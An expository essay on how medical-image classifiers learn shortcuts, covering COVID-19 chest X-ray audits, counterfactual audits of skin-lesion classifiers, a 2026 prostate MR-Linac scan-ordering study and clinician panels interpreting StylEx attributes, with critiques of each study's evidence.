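During the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learned. Others had gathered their 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites, while their 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

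The networks did well on new films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

Heat maps sometimes coloured the lungs, but they also coloured the edges of the films, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The watermark experiment showed that colour on a conspicuous marker is weak evidence that a model relies on it, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one.

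They compared these changes with the effects of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. This control matters because any pasted patch makes a film less like those the network was trained on. The reported p-values imply that no random patch had a stronger effect on the positive film, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to its top corners raised the odds about 700-fold, and only four of the 1,000 random patches had a stronger effect. These figures describe individual films, so they show that the networks responded to the letters and shoulders, but not how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

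DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. The Spanish data had the same difference in how patients were positioned, and networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help them wherever one sex is more often infected. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained in external testing came from shortcuts, and a network that can recognise sex does not necessarily use it to predict COVID-19.

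Later work has tried to find shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* uses networks, called detectives, that each recognise one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

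One of those three, BIMCV, had supplied the positive films for the Spanish data, and networks trained on the Spanish data had also failed elsewhere. The results are compatible because the negative films in the earlier audit came from another collection, and a model trained to detect one shortcut finds only that shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that picks out films for people to check. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

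### Skin photographs with one thing changed

Heat maps are better at showing a local feature, such as a marker in the corner of a film, than one that covers the whole picture, such as a tint. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to examine five classifiers of skin lesions, including two smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

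A generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared hundreds of pairs per classifier, in random order and under blinded conditions. They described in their own words how the two versions differed, which turned the pictures into testable claims.

The most frequent difference was that the lesion was darker, usually in the malignant version, which is a sign dermatologists use themselves. But in up to 42 percent of the pairs for one classifier, the dermatologists also noted that one version had pinker skin around the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether skin colour affected the classifiers by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs with an ordinary program instead of the generator. Making the photographs pinker shifted one classifier's output towards benign and another's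 towards malignant, consistent with the counterfactual images.

This result shows that the explanation was not wrong about the pink tint. The shortcut reading is by far the most likely, since lighting and camera settings produce the same tint. The other claims are less secure because no program could reliably add hair or an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else, so the evidence for those features still depends on the generator.

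Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to classify. They can reflect years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but the guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't mention them. The spots pushed some classifiers toward "benign" and others toward "malignant". If the spots are a real sign, some classifiers are probably using it in the wrong direction. Counting spots in new patients with and without melanoma would help settle the question, but this was not part of the audit.

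Dermatologists can also report only what they can see and name, so they could miss a pattern that has no name in dermatology. Even a difference they can name may have several possible causes. Darker background skin in a malignant version might reflect a darker skin tone or poorer light, and dermatologists could not tell which from the images.

Generators have improved since then. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated retinal images from real ones. Realism makes a counterfactual image easier to read, but it doesn't show that the change is a real sign of disease. A better check is to test the generator on a disease whose appearance is known. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, describes a generator that added or removed disease patterns in brain scans, and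 these patterns correlated highly with the true ones. Such a check can justify some trust in the generator before researchers use it to look for unknown signs.

### Putting prostate scans in order

A September 2026 study tested explanations on a task where the right answer is certain but the visible signs are subtle. Prostate cancer patients often receive radiotherapy in several sessions. An MR-Linac, which combines an MRI scanner with a radiation machine, scans the patient before each session. In *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images acquired during routine prostate radiotherapy*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify which of two scans of the same patient came first. They had scans from 761 patients, nearly all with five sessions about two days apart, and kept 152 patients for testing.

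A radiologist with over 15 years of experience did the same task on the first and last scans, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The radiologist then repeated the task with images that showed only the regions highlighted by the model's heat maps, a modified form of Grad-CAM, but did not see the maps themselves.

| Who ordered the scans | Scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | First and last session | 95% |
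| Radiologist | First and last session | 82% |
| Radiologist, highlighted regions only | First and last session | 72% |
| Model trained on all pairs of sessions | Planning scan and first session | 39% |

This design is better than asking the radiologist for an opinion of the maps, because each answer is right or wrong and the radiologist saw no colours that could be persuasive. The score of 72 percent (confidence interval 66 to 79) shows that the highlighted regions contain visible information about the order of the scans.

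The radiologist's score of 72 percent doesn't show that the maps found the best regions, or the ones the model used. Every image was centred on the prostate, so a fixed window in the middle would also have shown it. The main text describes no control with a fixed window, or with regions of the same size that the maps had left blank. If the radiologist had also scored 72 percent with a fixed window, the maps would have added nothing. The radiologist had also done the task before with the full images, which may have helped.

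The result also does not confirm a discovery. The radiologist gave similar reasons in both rounds, saying that the prostate had become darker and larger and that its borders had become less distinct. But the maps peaked most often inside the bladder (21 percent) and at the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis (19 percent). The peaks at the joint are surprising because little research has reported effects of radiation there, and the radiologist's success does not show whether radiation affects the joint.

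Park and colleagues also altered the model's input. Blanking out the prostate and bladder lowered accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, and blanking out boxes around them lowered it to 75 percent. With only the prostate and bladder visible, accuracy was 92 percent, so the model could do nearly as well without the joint. With only the outline of the prostate, accuracy was about 90 percent, so most of the performance could come from a change in the prostate's size and shape. The researchers did not report blanking out only the joint, which would be the most direct test of whether the model uses it.

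They then measured the organs. Between the first and last sessions, the prostate grew and darkened, which fits both the radiologist's account and earlier reports of temporary swelling. The bladder shrank, though how much a patient drinks also affects its size. The overall brightness of the images stayed stable, so scanner drift is an unlikely cause.

The planning scans gave a less expected result. Patients had received no radiation before either the planning scan or the first session, so Park and colleagues predicted that the model would do no better than guessing. It did clearly worse, at 39 percent (confidence interval 34 to 45). A model that responded only to radiotherapy should have scored near 50, yet Park and colleagues take the poor performance as a sign that the model responds to radiotherapy. The model tended to reverse the order of the scans, so something unrelated to radiation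 must have changed between them in a way that resembled the effects of treatment in reverse. Perhaps the bladder was fuller at the first session, or the prostate slightly smaller. Measuring both organs on the planning scans could test these explanations.

The changes may matter to patients. The model's output changed less during treatment in patients whose cancer later showed signs of returning, even after adjustment for known risk factors. However, this group had only 56 patients, and the analysis included patients whose scans had been used to train the model. The finding also concerns the output as a whole, so it is not evidence for the importance of any particular region of the heat map.

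All three readings remain possible for the joint. Park and colleagues suggest that it may only give the model context, for example as a fixed reference point, and say that its biological significance needs further study. All the scans came from one type of machine. A follow-up could measure the joint's brightness on other machines and compare the patients with others who had repeated scans but no radiation to the pelvis.

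### Can experts explain anything?

An expert who is told that a region matters can usually think of a reason. If radiologists had been asked why the pubic symphysis changes during radiotherapy, some would no doubt have suggested inflammation. People might then mistake a plausible reason for evidence of a discovery.

The study by Lang and colleagues is useful for examining this worry because it aimed to collect such hypotheses. It covered eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye, and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, separates an image into many attributes and can change one at a time. A program selected the attributes that most affected each classifier, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed what each attribute was and why it might help with the prediction.

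Some attributes were familiar signs, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart, and served as a check on the method. Others were surprising. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel thought this was because women of reproductive age are more often anaemic and more often wear eyeliner. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, perhaps because diabetes is associated with disease of the glands there. The diabetes classifier had an AUROC of only 0.70, while the researchers had aimed for about 0.8 or above.

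The paper also shows how easily an explanation can be made to fit a finding. Its results section says that darker, overexposed chest films made the classifier more likely to answer "abnormal", while its summary and discussion say that underexposed films did. The paper gives the same explanation for both versions, that sicker patients have a different kind of X-ray. Neither version supports this explanation, because it would account equally well for both.

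In another case, higher collarbones lowered the probability that a classifier would identify a patient as Black. The panel considered two explanations, that hospitals might take more portable films of Black patients and that differences in bone density might affect posture. Lang and colleagues noted that both implied the opposite result. They suggested that an unusual mix of patients in the training data might be responsible, and called for further investigation.

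As a simple safeguard, a panel could see each attribute and write down the direction its explanation implies before learning which way the attribute moved the classifier. Someone guessing would get at least nine out of ten directions right only about 1 percent of the time. The organisers could also mix in attributes that have no effect on the classifier. If the panel explained those just as readily, its explanations would deserve little weight.

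Separating the description of a change from its explanation also helps. The dermatologists in the skin audit only had to say what differed between two images, and two of them did so independently. A description such as "pinker" involves less speculation than a theory about glands, and a program can test the description directly.

Even with these precautions, establishing that a feature is a real sign of disease takes measurements in new patients, preferably by people who did not propose the hypothesis. To test whether the classifier responds to eyeliner, researchers could photograph the same people minutes apart, before and after they remove it. If the predicted probability of low haemoglobin falls, the classifier is responding to the make-up, because their blood has not changed.

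Checking the retinal network's result would require a larger study. One of the network's attributes linked more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, with male sex, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested. The panel proposed that this might be because the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. Researchers could measure how visible these vessels are in new photographs of men and women matched for both. If the difference disappeared, the panel's explanation would gain support. If it persisted in several populations, ophthalmologists would have reason to re-examine the earlier research.
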